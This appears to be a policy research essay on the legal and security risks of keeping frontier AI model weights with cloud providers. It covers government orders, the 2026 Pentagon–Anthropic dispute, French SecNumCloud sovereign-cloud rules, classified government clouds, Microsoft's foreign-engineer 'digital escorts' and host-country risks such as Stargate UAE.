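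If only the developer holds the encryption key, the provider can comply with a warrant by handing over a file it can't read. The Stored Communications Act doesn't require the provider to break the encryption. Prosecutors could then demand the key from the developer. The developer couldn't refuse by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because companies don't have one, but it would know about the demand and could ask a judge to limit it.

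Prosecutors could ask the provider to copy the weights from memory while the model runs, although a warrant for stored files might not authorise that. If the weights run in an enclave on another company's chips, the government may also need an order against the chipmaker, or a technician willing to attack the hardware. Customer-held keys and an enclave together make it much harder for the government to get the weights without the developer knowing.

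### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work, even when no crime or foreign target is involved. The Act also protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply, so a developer might not be able to sue a host that broke their contract on the government's orders.

It is much less clear that the Act could make a host hand over weights. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. AWS sells access to Claude but not copies of its weights, so it would have a good reason to refuse. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. An order for more access to Claude would be easier to defend, though a company can also refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale.

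The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed those terms in 2026. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

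*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips) reports that some experts thought this use of the Act would be unprecedented. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that its legality would depend on what the government demanded, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat by the Friday deadline and chose the supply chain label and a government-wide ban instead, so no court had to decide the question.

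The government threatened to compel Anthropic, not a cloud provider, and it sought Claude's services rather than a copy of the weights. It had little need for a copy just to run the model, because Claude was already running on the Pentagon's systems through partners' platforms. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down those models. The disputed restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy were only contractual. A copy of the weights would have helped more if the Pentagon wanted to retrain Claude so that it would stop refusing certain tasks.

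On 27 February, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the announcement, taken literally, would have forced them to stop hosting Claude. The formal notice was narrower, and Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. All three kept offering Claude to non-defence customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

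In August the district court ruled the measures unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban. In September a different court upheld a separate designation under a broader law, by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet answered on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

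### Is a lawful order a security failure?

One could reasonably argue that a lawful order to hand over the weights isn't a security threat, because security is meant to stop theft, and a court that orders a search after hearing evidence isn't stealing. A developer that put its weights beyond the reach of any warrant could also hide evidence of its own crimes. And if a model became dangerous, many people would want an elected government to be able to take control of it from a reckless company. A government that can compel the host can usually compel the developer too, so elaborate defences against the host might only lead the government to serve its order on the developer instead.

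A copy of the weights that a government obtains lawfully can still leak. The National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2017. Attackers soon used one in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Systems that give a government lawful access can also attract spies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that Chinese hackers inside American telephone networks had copied information covered by court-ordered requests. A developer worried about foreign spies therefore has a security reason to care how many copies its own government holds.

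An order that looks lawful may also turn out to be unlawful. Anthropic won an injunction a month after Hegseth's announcement and a final judgment five months after that. The courts could still undo much of the harm because it consisted mainly of bans and lost contracts. If a provider had handed over the weights in February under an order that a judge cancelled in August, the judge could have told the government to delete its copies, but nobody outside the government could have been sure that it had deleted them.

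The case for treating a lawful order as legitimate is strongest when the order goes to the developer, which can contest it in court, and weakest when a secret order goes to the host, which has less to lose from handing over somebody else's model. RAND puts such orders in the same category as bribed executives, and in both cases the developer may never learn that another copy exists. A developer can accept its government's right to demand the weights and still insist on holding the keys, so that the government has to ask the developer.

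## How do sovereign cloud rules keep foreign providers out?

France's SecNumCloud rules cap foreign ownership of a cloud provider and deny foreign suppliers any technical means of getting customers' data. They protect well against an American order served on Google or Microsoft, but less well against the other provider-side attackers. Model weights also don't always count as data the rules protect.

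Three American companies hold more than 60 percent of the European cloud market, according to the French Senate report *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025). Many European public bodies want these companies' technology but don't want to depend on the companies or on the American government, which can give the companies orders under the CLOUD Act and Section 702. Storing the data in Europe doesn't prevent such orders. Richard also lists Chinese and Indian laws with a similar reach.

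ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, doesn't think encrypting data solves the problem either, mainly because customers usually keep their encryption keys in the cloud too. An AI developer that holds its own keys avoids that objection, but still has to decrypt the weights on the provider's machines to run the model.

### Microsoft's testimony

In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that senators asked about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for schools and town halls. Carniaux said he couldn't guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French authorisation. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide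 the data".

Microsoft said in its defence that it contests unfounded requests and that none had affected a European company in recent years, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. AWS similarly says in the *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European cloud that it has disclosed no business or government content stored outside the United States to the American government since it began counting in 2020.

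The law already implied that no American company could honestly give that guarantee, and the testimony confirmed it. Microsoft might have to hand over data. The companies' records suggest that this rarely happens to business customers, but those records mostly concern ordinary business files. A frontier model would be a far more tempting target, and a single order could be enough to get it.

### What SecNumCloud requires

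ANSSI awards the SecNumCloud qualification to individual cloud services. Since 2023 the French state has required it for particularly sensitive data held on commercial clouds. An official told the Assemblée nationale in March 2026 that seventeen providers had the qualification.

The current rules, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), require a provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. No single company based outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of its capital or voting rights, and all such companies together may hold no more than 39 percent. Google could therefore own 24 percent of a provider and Microsoft 15 percent, but two American companies with 20 percent each would exceed the combined limit. Non-EU shareholders also can't have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board, which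 stops a hyperscaler from using a contract to get around the ownership limits and gain control.

These caps wouldn't help much if a hyperscaler could read the data through software it supplied. ANSSI therefore requires that a foreign supplier, or a supplier under foreign control, be technically unable to obtain customers' data. The rule also covers logs, certificates and administrators' identities, all of which could help an intruder plan an attack.

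The provider must also be able to run the service without the supplier, unless the supplier itself has the SecNumCloud qualification. The provider can meet this condition with its own skills or with services available from at least two other companies.

Other rules restrict where the work happens. The provider must store and process data in the EU and administer the service from there. Customer support staff may work elsewhere, but the provider must control and supervise their access from within the EU. An engineer who hasn't passed the provider's vetting can repair equipment remotely only through a secure gateway, where a vetted employee watches in real time and can block any action.

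The provider must also be able to inspect incoming software updates and outgoing technical data, such as billing records and incident logs. It does this on its own machines in a separate zone. This makes it harder for a supplier to hide stolen data in a diagnostic report. However, the rule on outgoing data doesn't cover the customer's own traffic, so a thief with the customer's login could send stolen data out that way instead.

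ANSSI makes modest claims about the security that qualification provides. Its summary for customers, *SecNumCloud fournisseurs service cloud*, promises robustness against "the most common" cyberattacks, which wouldn't normally include a major state operation. The rules also state that qualification doesn't show a provider can hold classified defence information. Nor is it equivalent to one of RAND's higher security levels, because its most unusual rules concern law and ownership, which RAND's levels barely cover.

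Qualified services cost about 25 to 40 percent more than the same provider's ordinary ones, according to Richard. A ministry might accept that premium for its files, but it would be a serious expense for a developer that spends billions on computing.

### The dispute over a European scheme

France wanted similar rules across the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has spent years preparing EUCS, a common certification scheme for cloud services. In 2023 France got a "high+" level into a working draft, with requirements taken from SecNumCloud, and the German and Italian economy ministers supported it.

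Richard reports that Germany moved away from this position after AWS announced a €7.8 billion investment in a sovereign cloud there. American trade associations also complained to their government that the French approach threatened American economic interests and national security. By April 2024, "high+" had disappeared from the working documents.

Supporters of such rules argue that a service can have excellent defences against hackers and still have to give a foreign government the data. *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, from the digital security industry group Eurosmart, uses this argument to support certificates that include non-technical requirements. Opponents can reply that a provider's nationality doesn't make its software safer. Richard is sympathetic to the French rules but warns that imposing them on every public contract could unlawfully discriminate against foreign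 companies. France's competition authority adds that the cost of qualifying might shut out new European providers, which the rules could otherwise help.

In January 2026 the European Commission sided with opponents of sovereignty requirements in certification. Its proposed new Cybersecurity Act would base certificates only on technical criteria, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The Commission hasn't abandoned sovereignty altogether. Its *Cybersecurity package questions and answers* says that the new act and a planned law on cloud and AI development will cover non-technical risks, after which work on EUCS will resume.

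The proposal was still under debate in May, when the industry group DIGITALEUROPE's *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) called for changes to it. The EU doesn't appear to have adopted EUCS since. If the Commission's position prevails, developers will be able to use a European certificate to judge how well a provider keeps out hackers, but not which governments can give the provider orders.

### A local company running American software

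Under the French rules, a hyperscaler can still enter the market by supplying the technology and letting a European company run it. Google does this through S3NS, a joint venture majority-owned by the French defence company Thales. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, nearly 200 S3NS employees operate the data centres and decide who can access the data. S3NS's main service, PREMI3NS, received the qualification in December 2025.

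S3NS doesn't let Google install updates directly. It first sends each one to a quarantine environment with no customer data, where automated tools take the code apart, check it against security criteria, and compare its behaviour with the previous version's. S3NS then decides whether to install the update. It can also read Google's source code.

This is a much stronger safeguard than a promise from Google, but people can examine only a tiny fraction of the updates themselves. Thales says about five million components are updated each year, or nearly 14,000 a day. The tools might catch a program that suddenly sends files to California. They would be less likely to catch a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake and does nothing until an attacker exploits it.

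S3NS also sells CRYPT3NS, a cheaper compromise that adds encryption and location controls to Google's ordinary cloud regions. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) contrasts it with PREMI3NS, which has its own computing, storage and network equipment. With CRYPT3NS, S3NS holds the keys outside Google's infrastructure, but Google still runs the machines, so the service has the usual weakness of customer-held keys.

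Bleu, a French company set up by Orange and Capgemini, uses the same model with Microsoft's software. Delos, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, does the same for the German public sector. Google and Thales are extending their arrangement to Germany through a new company that Thales will own outright. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud* reports that the two companies aim to make the service generally available by the end of 2026.

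Critics doubt that a French operator makes much difference if the software is American. A member of the Assemblée nationale complained that Bleu and S3NS look French but still depend on American technology. *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, calls this kind of dependence insidious because it lies in the layers that manage and secure a system, where customers don't see it.

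The criticism is strongest on long-term independence. If the US government forbade Google to send updates, S3NS could keep its machines running for a while, but its 200 employees could hardly do the work of Google's engineers for years. The criticism is weaker on weight theft, because a thief needs a way to get data out, and S3NS controls the buildings, the administrator accounts and the installation of updates.

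### A separate subsidiary of the hyperscaler

AWS kept both the technology and the ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026. It holds the cloud through a group of German companies that it owns, which have their own managers, staff and security centre. Only EU residents may control daily operations, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens. An advisory board of five EU citizens, at least two of whom have no connection to Amazon, oversees sovereignty issues.

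AWS says its European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from its other regions and has no critical dependence on infrastructure outside the EU. AWS also gives selected EU-resident employees the source code they would need to keep the services running, according to Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough?* AWS doesn't say in its FAQ who writes the updates or whether anyone independent checks them. Critics quoted in InfoQ's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) asked whether code written in the United States could contain a way to access the cloud remotely or turn it off.

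Amazon owns the German companies, so they would fail SecNumCloud's 24 percent ownership limit however many Europeans they employ. The owner of a German limited company can normally give its managing directors binding instructions, although they may refuse to break the law. Strict hiring rules make it harder for an American employee to reach the data, but they don't make the cloud independent of Amazon.

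| Service | Who holds the keys | Who installs updates | If the American company gets an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3NS (PREMI3NS) | S3NS or the customer | S3NS, after testing them in quarantine | Google has no direct access and would need to get altered software past S3NS |
| S3NS (CRYPT3NS) | S3NS, outside Google's systems | Google | Google can hand over encrypted files, and may be able to read data in use |
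| Bleu and Delos | On this model, the local operator or the customer | On this model, the local operator | Microsoft would face the same difficulty as Google does with PREMI3NS |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's key service, which AWS says its staff can't read, or the customer | AWS | Amazon could instruct its subsidiary, which might refuse under EU law or lack the technical means |

### An order from Washington

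If an American court ordered Amazon to produce files from its German cloud, Amazon could argue that it has no practical control over them because only its European staff can reach them. Prosecutors could answer that Amazon owns the company that employs those staff. The prosecutors' position looks stronger because, according to Richard's report, the CLOUD Act extends to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

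European law would conflict with an American order for data held in Europe. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, doesn't recognise a foreign court's order for personal data unless it rests on an international agreement. Model weights normally aren't personal data, but the EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU. AWS's German managers could therefore have to choose between following Amazon's instructions and obeying European law. If they refused the instructions, Amazon could face penalties in America.

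AWS's best defence is technical. It says it can respond to an order only where it is able to, and the new cloud's virtual machines all run on Nitro. It is unclear whether an American court could make Amazon change Nitro, and this is just as unclear for machines in Germany as in Virginia.

Google would have a simpler answer to an order for data stored on PREMI3NS, because it neither holds the data nor controls the company that does. To get the data, a court would have to make Google attack its partner through a software update, which would be a much larger demand than handing over a file.

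Even so, the protection from non-European law that ANSSI describes can sound more complete than it is. AWS notes that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, not just to companies based there. A European owner that does business in the United States might therefore receive an order itself. It could fight the order in court or refuse to comply, but the ownership caps wouldn't remove the American court's jurisdiction.

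### Protecting weights with rules made for documents

Imagine a developer that rents machines from S3NS and runs its model on them. The weights are then a customer's data, and all of SecNumCloud's protections apply. How much they help depends on the attacker:

- A foreign government can no longer get the weights just by serving an order on the hyperscaler. The French government could still order S3NS to hand them over, and an American court could still order an American developer to do so. This makes the arrangement more useful to a European developer that fears Washington than to an American one.
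- The hyperscaler's management loses its easiest routes, but Thales' management gains physical control of the machines. Thales doesn't sell a rival frontier model, so it has less reason to steal one than Google has. It also has close ties to the French state, which is a major shareholder.
- Rogue staff at Google would have trouble getting in, and S3NS has far fewer employees than a hyperscaler. But a bribed S3NS technician could attack a server much as a bribed Google technician could.
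- A state intruder with a forged login to Google's or Microsoft's global service, like the ones used in Storm-0558, shouldn't be able to use it on a cloud with its own identity system. But a flaw in the shared software would exist in both places, and quarantine means that the repair may reach the sovereign cloud later.

The local operator (Thales), the software maker (Google) and the chipmaker (Nvidia) are separate companies, which has some value. Google's executives can write the software but, unlike Thales' executives, can't open the servers. Cloud Landscape's directory page *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)* lists Nvidia H100 accelerators on PREMI3NS, so a developer might add confidential computing on chips that neither Google nor Thales makes. The developer would still rely on American chips and firmware.

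The rules work differently if S3NS sells the model as part of its own service, as AWS sells Claude on Bedrock. The protected data would then be the prompts and files of S3NS's customers, and an American AI developer would be one of the foreign suppliers the rules keep out. The developer would have no technical means of reading the prompts, so it couldn't watch for misuse itself. The rule on operating without a supplier would probably also prevent it from switching the model off remotely. It would have to place its weights on machines it couldn't supervise and trust S3NS to protect them.

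Thales planned to offer Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, on S3NS from the third quarter of 2026. This sovereign version need not include Google's strongest model, and there is no clear public example of a developer serving its most capable model from any of these clouds. If Google served its most capable Gemini model from S3NS, Thales would run the cloud holding the weights, and Google would have to decide how far to trust Thales with them.

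## Why do governments trust hyperscalers with classified secrets?

American intelligence agencies have kept classified secrets on a commercial provider's cloud since 2014, and the Pentagon now does too. The providers build regions for this work separate from those ordinary customers rent, staff them with American citizens who hold security clearances, and let the government inspect them. The CIA's use of AWS doesn't show that AWS is safe enough for an AI company, because an AI company can buy only some of the protections the CIA gets, and AWS has more reason to want a rival's model than classified secrets.

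### How the CIA chose Amazon

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for a cloud that all the intelligence agencies could use. It wanted the provider to install a copy of its own public cloud on government premises and run it there, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a decision by GAO, the federal office that hears complaints about government contracts. The contract could last ten years and was worth up to $600 million in its base period.

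Amazon won the CIA contract in February 2013, although the agency put Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million. The evaluators preferred Amazon's technology and thought agencies would be more likely to adopt it. Security was graded pass or fail, and both companies met the minimum requirements, so the award doesn't show that the CIA found Amazon safer than IBM.

IBM complained, partly about a clause on malicious software. The CIA's original terms required the contractor to promise to try to keep all the software it supplied free of viruses that could damage systems or reveal data. After choosing Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit the promise to software Amazon had developed itself. GAO ruled that the change was unfair to IBM. Amazon then sued. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Wheeler (2013) agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant and let the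 contract go ahead. Other terms may have covered the gap, but an AI developer has little reason to expect a hyperscaler to vouch for its suppliers' code more readily than Amazon did for the CIA.

AWS opened its Top Secret region in 2014, which it called the first air-gapped commercial cloud, and added a Secret region in 2017. By June 2025 it had two Top Secret regions and had announced a second Secret region, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025).

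Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share a Pentagon contract covering unclassified, secret and top-secret data, according to PBS's *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all get a piece of the Pentagon’s* (2022) reports that the contract runs through 2028 and followed the cancellation of an earlier one. In principle, the Pentagon can now move work away from a provider that lets it down.

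### GovCloud and the impact levels

AWS GovCloud, which opened in 2011, is a restricted region for sensitive but unclassified work, and AWSInsider (2017) describes it as separate from the Secret region. A developer that follows RAND's advice to use GovCloud at SL3 therefore does not get the protection the CIA gets.

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into four "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The table follows the January 2025 edition of the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* from DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency.

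| Impact level | Data | Who may share the infrastructure | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Anyone | Any nationality |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified | Mainly government bodies and their contractors | Americans and other "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems | Federal users, physically separate from other customers | Same as level 4 |
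| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Federal users, in a closed network | US citizens with clearances |

GovCloud is meant for data at levels 4 and 5. Top Secret data is above the scale, and AWS says its Top Secret cloud is accredited under the intelligence agencies' own rules.

### What the government requires

A level 6 service runs on dedicated machines in a building approved for classified information. Its control plane, which might otherwise be exposed to forged logins like Storm-0558's, is also inside the closed network. For services connected to the Pentagon's secret network, even the provider's administrators must log in with credentials from that network. A hacker who stole one of the provider's commercial signing keys would find it much harder to get in.

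DISA's reason for vetting the provider's staff is that "they can potentially gain access to the information through their duties". Administrators at level 6 need at least a Secret clearance, and a deeper investigation if misconduct in their job could affect the whole government. Even cleaners need a background investigation or an escort to enter the server rooms.

The government also vets the provider's leaders. The provider needs a facility clearance, and the people who manage the service need personal clearances, "including top-level corporate management". A provider without these must show it can get them. The clearance process lets the government check executives for debts, foreign ties and past misconduct before trusting them, though it can't guarantee their honesty. None of the AI developers' published policies includes a similar requirement for a cloud provider's executives.

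DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation, and then an official at each agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider must report significant changes and submit to continuous monitoring. DISA can revoke its authorisation, but calls this an extreme measure and prefers to work with the provider to fix problems.

DISA also explains how part of a commercial data centre can count as Pentagon premises. The Pentagon's machines go in a locked cage, room or set of cabinets, with their own management network and an entry system that logs everyone who enters or leaves. The building's owner monitors the outside of this space, and DISA strongly recommends that the Pentagon run its own cameras and motion detectors inside. This would avoid a problem Habryka raised about Anthropic, which he doubted could see its providers' camera footage.

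Under these rules, the government partly trusts the hyperscaler. It still relies heavily on the company's ordinary software, because DISA expects a level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. A flaw that an engineer hid in the commercial version could carry over to the secret one.

### The digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, but many of Microsoft's experts worked abroad. Microsoft therefore hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts". An engineer abroad would describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system.

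The escorts often didn't understand the commands. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop the idea, replied that audit logs and other safeguards left very little risk. Logs would help an investigator only after the script had run.

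The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Uses Chinese Engineers to Maintain Pentagon Systems, Investigation Finds* identifies the data as levels 4 and 5, so the classified regions were not involved. ProPublica described an opportunity for spies, not a known theft. The case still matters for model weights because Microsoft could claim to have followed the access rule. A cleared American entered every command, but an engineer whom the Chinese government could pressure chose the commands. The SL5 draft also relies on escorts for outside technicians, and those escorts would need to know enough to recognise a harmful repair.

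The inspections didn't catch the problem either. Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan mentions escorts for "non-screened personnel" but doesn't say that some of these personnel were foreigners working in China. DISA accepted it. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said he hadn't known about the practice and blamed a failure to ask "the perfect question".

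Microsoft had also chosen and paid the outside assessor, Kratos, as the rules allow. A former Microsoft employee described this as paying for the desired outcome, but Kratos denied this. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Pentagon systems that July. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access those systems, as ProPublica reported. In August he announced an outside audit, an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code, and a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, the letter was milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract.

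The Pentagon's revised rules are less strict than Hegseth's statement. They ban staff from adversarial countries but let other foreigners work under escort. The escort must now be technically qualified in the system, and the provider must log both people's identities, the foreigner's country, and every command, ProPublica reports. This fixes the most obvious weakness, though it may be hard to find enough cleared people with the right skills. By August 2026 DISA's guide was on its seventh release, which has more questions for providers about personnel and access, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) by the compliance company InfusionPoints.

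Other providers may have had similar arrangements. AWS and Google declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked about escorts, and Oracle didn't respond.

### Frontier models in classified regions

In January 2025, AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud (AWS News Feed, 2025). According to Nextgov, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, later called the use of a new chatbot and other AI tools in secret and top-secret clouds "a gamechanger".

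Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so its launch doesn't show what agencies are running in late 2026. The launch is an especially poor guide to the Pentagon's choices because of its dispute with Anthropic. There doesn't appear to be a complete public list of frontier models on classified clouds. When Amazon opened a classified service to defence contractors in 2026, it advertised generative AI without naming a model.

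Even less is public about who controls the weights. An air-gapped region can't send prompts to a developer's servers on the internet, so it needs its own copy of the model, which AWS runs. The launch summary includes a promise that AWS won't share customers' content with the model's developer. It doesn't cover who holds the keys to the weights, whether Anthropic can inspect the copy, or who would delete it if the arrangement ended.

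The isolation of a classified cloud protects the government's secrets from almost everyone, including the developer. It probably protects the weights well against ordinary hackers too, and such a cloud may be one of the safest places to keep them from a foreign spy. But it may also be one of the hardest places for their owner to supervise them, because a developer without cleared staff of its own can't check how they are protected and has to trust AWS and the government. Anthropic, for example, had no control over the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems.

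### What a private developer can buy

Some of the government's advantages depend on being a government, but others come from its contracts, which a large AI developer could copy. DFARS's *239.7602-1 General* (2025), part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules, directs the Pentagon to generally buy cloud services on commercial terms that fit federal law and its own needs.

| What the government can do | What a developer could get by contract |
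|---|---|
| Exclude the provider's ordinary staff | Most of this, if it pays for dedicated machines, a separate control plane and a small named team |
| Investigate the people who remain | Background checks, interviews and a veto over individuals, but no search of intelligence files |
| Vet the provider's executives | Very little |
| Inspect the service | Audits, notice of changes and its own cameras, if the provider agrees |
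| Punish a breach | Damages and the right to leave, but not prosecution |

A developer might improve on the government's inspections. It could hire the assessor itself, which would remove the conflict of interest that critics saw in Microsoft's payments to Kratos. It could also ask who decides which commands to run, where those people are, and which governments can give them orders. The Pentagon went years without clear answers to those questions, so a developer should insist on seeing a repair from start to finish instead of relying on a security plan.

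A developer would find it harder to replace the government's power to punish a provider. Stealing weights is already a crime, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and they won't bring one if the theft leaves no evidence. Threatening to leave is also weak if no other provider has enough chips. The Pentagon had four suppliers and billions of dollars to spend, yet its published response to Microsoft was a warning letter and an audit.

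The comparison with the CIA is weakest when the possible thief is the provider's own management. Amazon has little commercial use for the names of spies or the positions of submarines, and its executives would risk prison and their government business by taking them. But a rival's model could directly improve Amazon's own products. The government's long experience with AWS is good evidence that the company can keep outsiders and ordinary employees away from data, but much weaker evidence that management would resist taking data it wanted.

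A developer might be able to move its weights into a classified cloud instead. Amazon's 2026 service, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, lets cleared contractors and research institutions run their own classified workloads. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that the service should cut the time needed to set up a secret environment from months to days. The arms maker Northrop Grumman was the first to use it. AWS also offers commercial companies access to its Top Secret cloud through the facilities of a partner, Westway.

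These services are for classified work, and the weights of a commercial chatbot normally aren't classified. A developer with a defence contract might be able to keep a special military version of its model there, but it couldn't serve the public from a network with no internet connection. It would also need to keep the government's approval, which a developer can lose quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026.

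A developer also has a legal problem that the government doesn't, because keeping its weights under American jurisdiction wouldn't protect them from an American order aimed at the developer itself. DISA requires Pentagon data to stay under exclusive American jurisdiction so that foreign governments can't seize it. At level 4, it also makes providers show that they can hand over another customer's data in a search without releasing the Pentagon's. A developer could ask for the same separation, which would protect its weights from a warrant aimed at another customer.

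## Does the host country matter when weights are stored abroad?

The host country matters because its government controls the territory where the data centre stands. It can give orders to local staff, search the building or send in soldiers, and no contract with a cloud provider removes those powers. An American warrant can still reach weights that an American company holds abroad, so storing them there exposes them to the host government in addition to the American one.

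OpenAI already appears to run recent models on machines in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so the models' weights are probably there, at least while they run.

### What a host state can do

A foreign intelligence service that wants weights in Virginia has to hack its way in, recruit someone or send an agent. The government of the country where the machines stand has easier options:

- **Ordering local staff.** A technician who lives in the country, with his family nearby, can't safely refuse an order from its security service. Local law may also forbid him to tell his employer.
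- **Inspecting or seizing machines.** Customs officers can hold servers at the port before anyone installs them, and safety inspectors can enter the building later.
- **Controlling entry and power.** The government can refuse visas to the developer's own guards and engineers. Cutting the electricity wouldn't give it the weights, since ordinary memory loses its contents without power, but the threat could help it bargain for access.
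- **Using force.** Soldiers don't need a login.

These powers weaken confidential computing in particular. The cheap attacks on protected memory require physical access to the server, and a host government can get it by replacing the guards.

During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, RAND's main example of a military takeover, soldiers entered data centres and ordered technicians to switch off the internet. The New York Times reported that they also cut wires without knowing what the wires did. An army can evidently take over a data centre within hours, and the staff can't be expected to stop it. But these soldiers wanted to shut down the network. A government that wanted to copy model weights would have to send engineers too.

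Telenor, a Norwegian phone company with a large business in Myanmar, then had a problem closer to the one an AI developer would face. The new regime pressed it to activate interception equipment. Telenor chose to leave the country, and in 2022 it sold the business, including its network and customer records, to a buyer whose local partner had reported links to the army. Its management in Norway could refuse to cooperate but couldn't move the network out of Myanmar. An AI developer in that position would be better off if it had time to delete its weights before leaving.

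### Who runs Stargate UAE?

The largest foreign site planned for an American developer is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that President Trump announced during a visit in May 2025. According to the official statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, the Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

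Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Elsewhere, a developer can hope that its provider would resist a secret government order, or at least seek legal advice. In Abu Dhabi, the official most likely to want such an order also controls the provider. The threats from the provider's management and from legal compulsion, which call for different defences in most countries, are therefore nearly the same there.

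OpenAI and Oracle's role as operators is therefore an important safeguard. But the official statement doesn't make clear whether "operated by" means that their employees do everything inside the building, or that the two companies run the software while G42's data centre company, Khazna, supplies the guards and electricians.

Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are late or nearly so. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi investment fund Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of 2026 (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). They were almost finished by early October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that any model runs at the site.

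### Are frontier weights already in the UAE?

OpenAI's weights have probably reached the UAE by another route. Through a service called "inference residency", OpenAI lets some ChatGPT customers keep the GPU work on their content in Europe, the United States or the UAE. A GPU can't run a model without its weights, so this service almost certainly puts readable weights on machines in the UAE.

OpenAI's help pages conflict on which weights those are. One lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists the whole GPT-5.6 family, and *Data residency for ChatGPT* lists only GPT-5.2. The pages presumably date from different months. All the listed models are recent, though not necessarily OpenAI's strongest.

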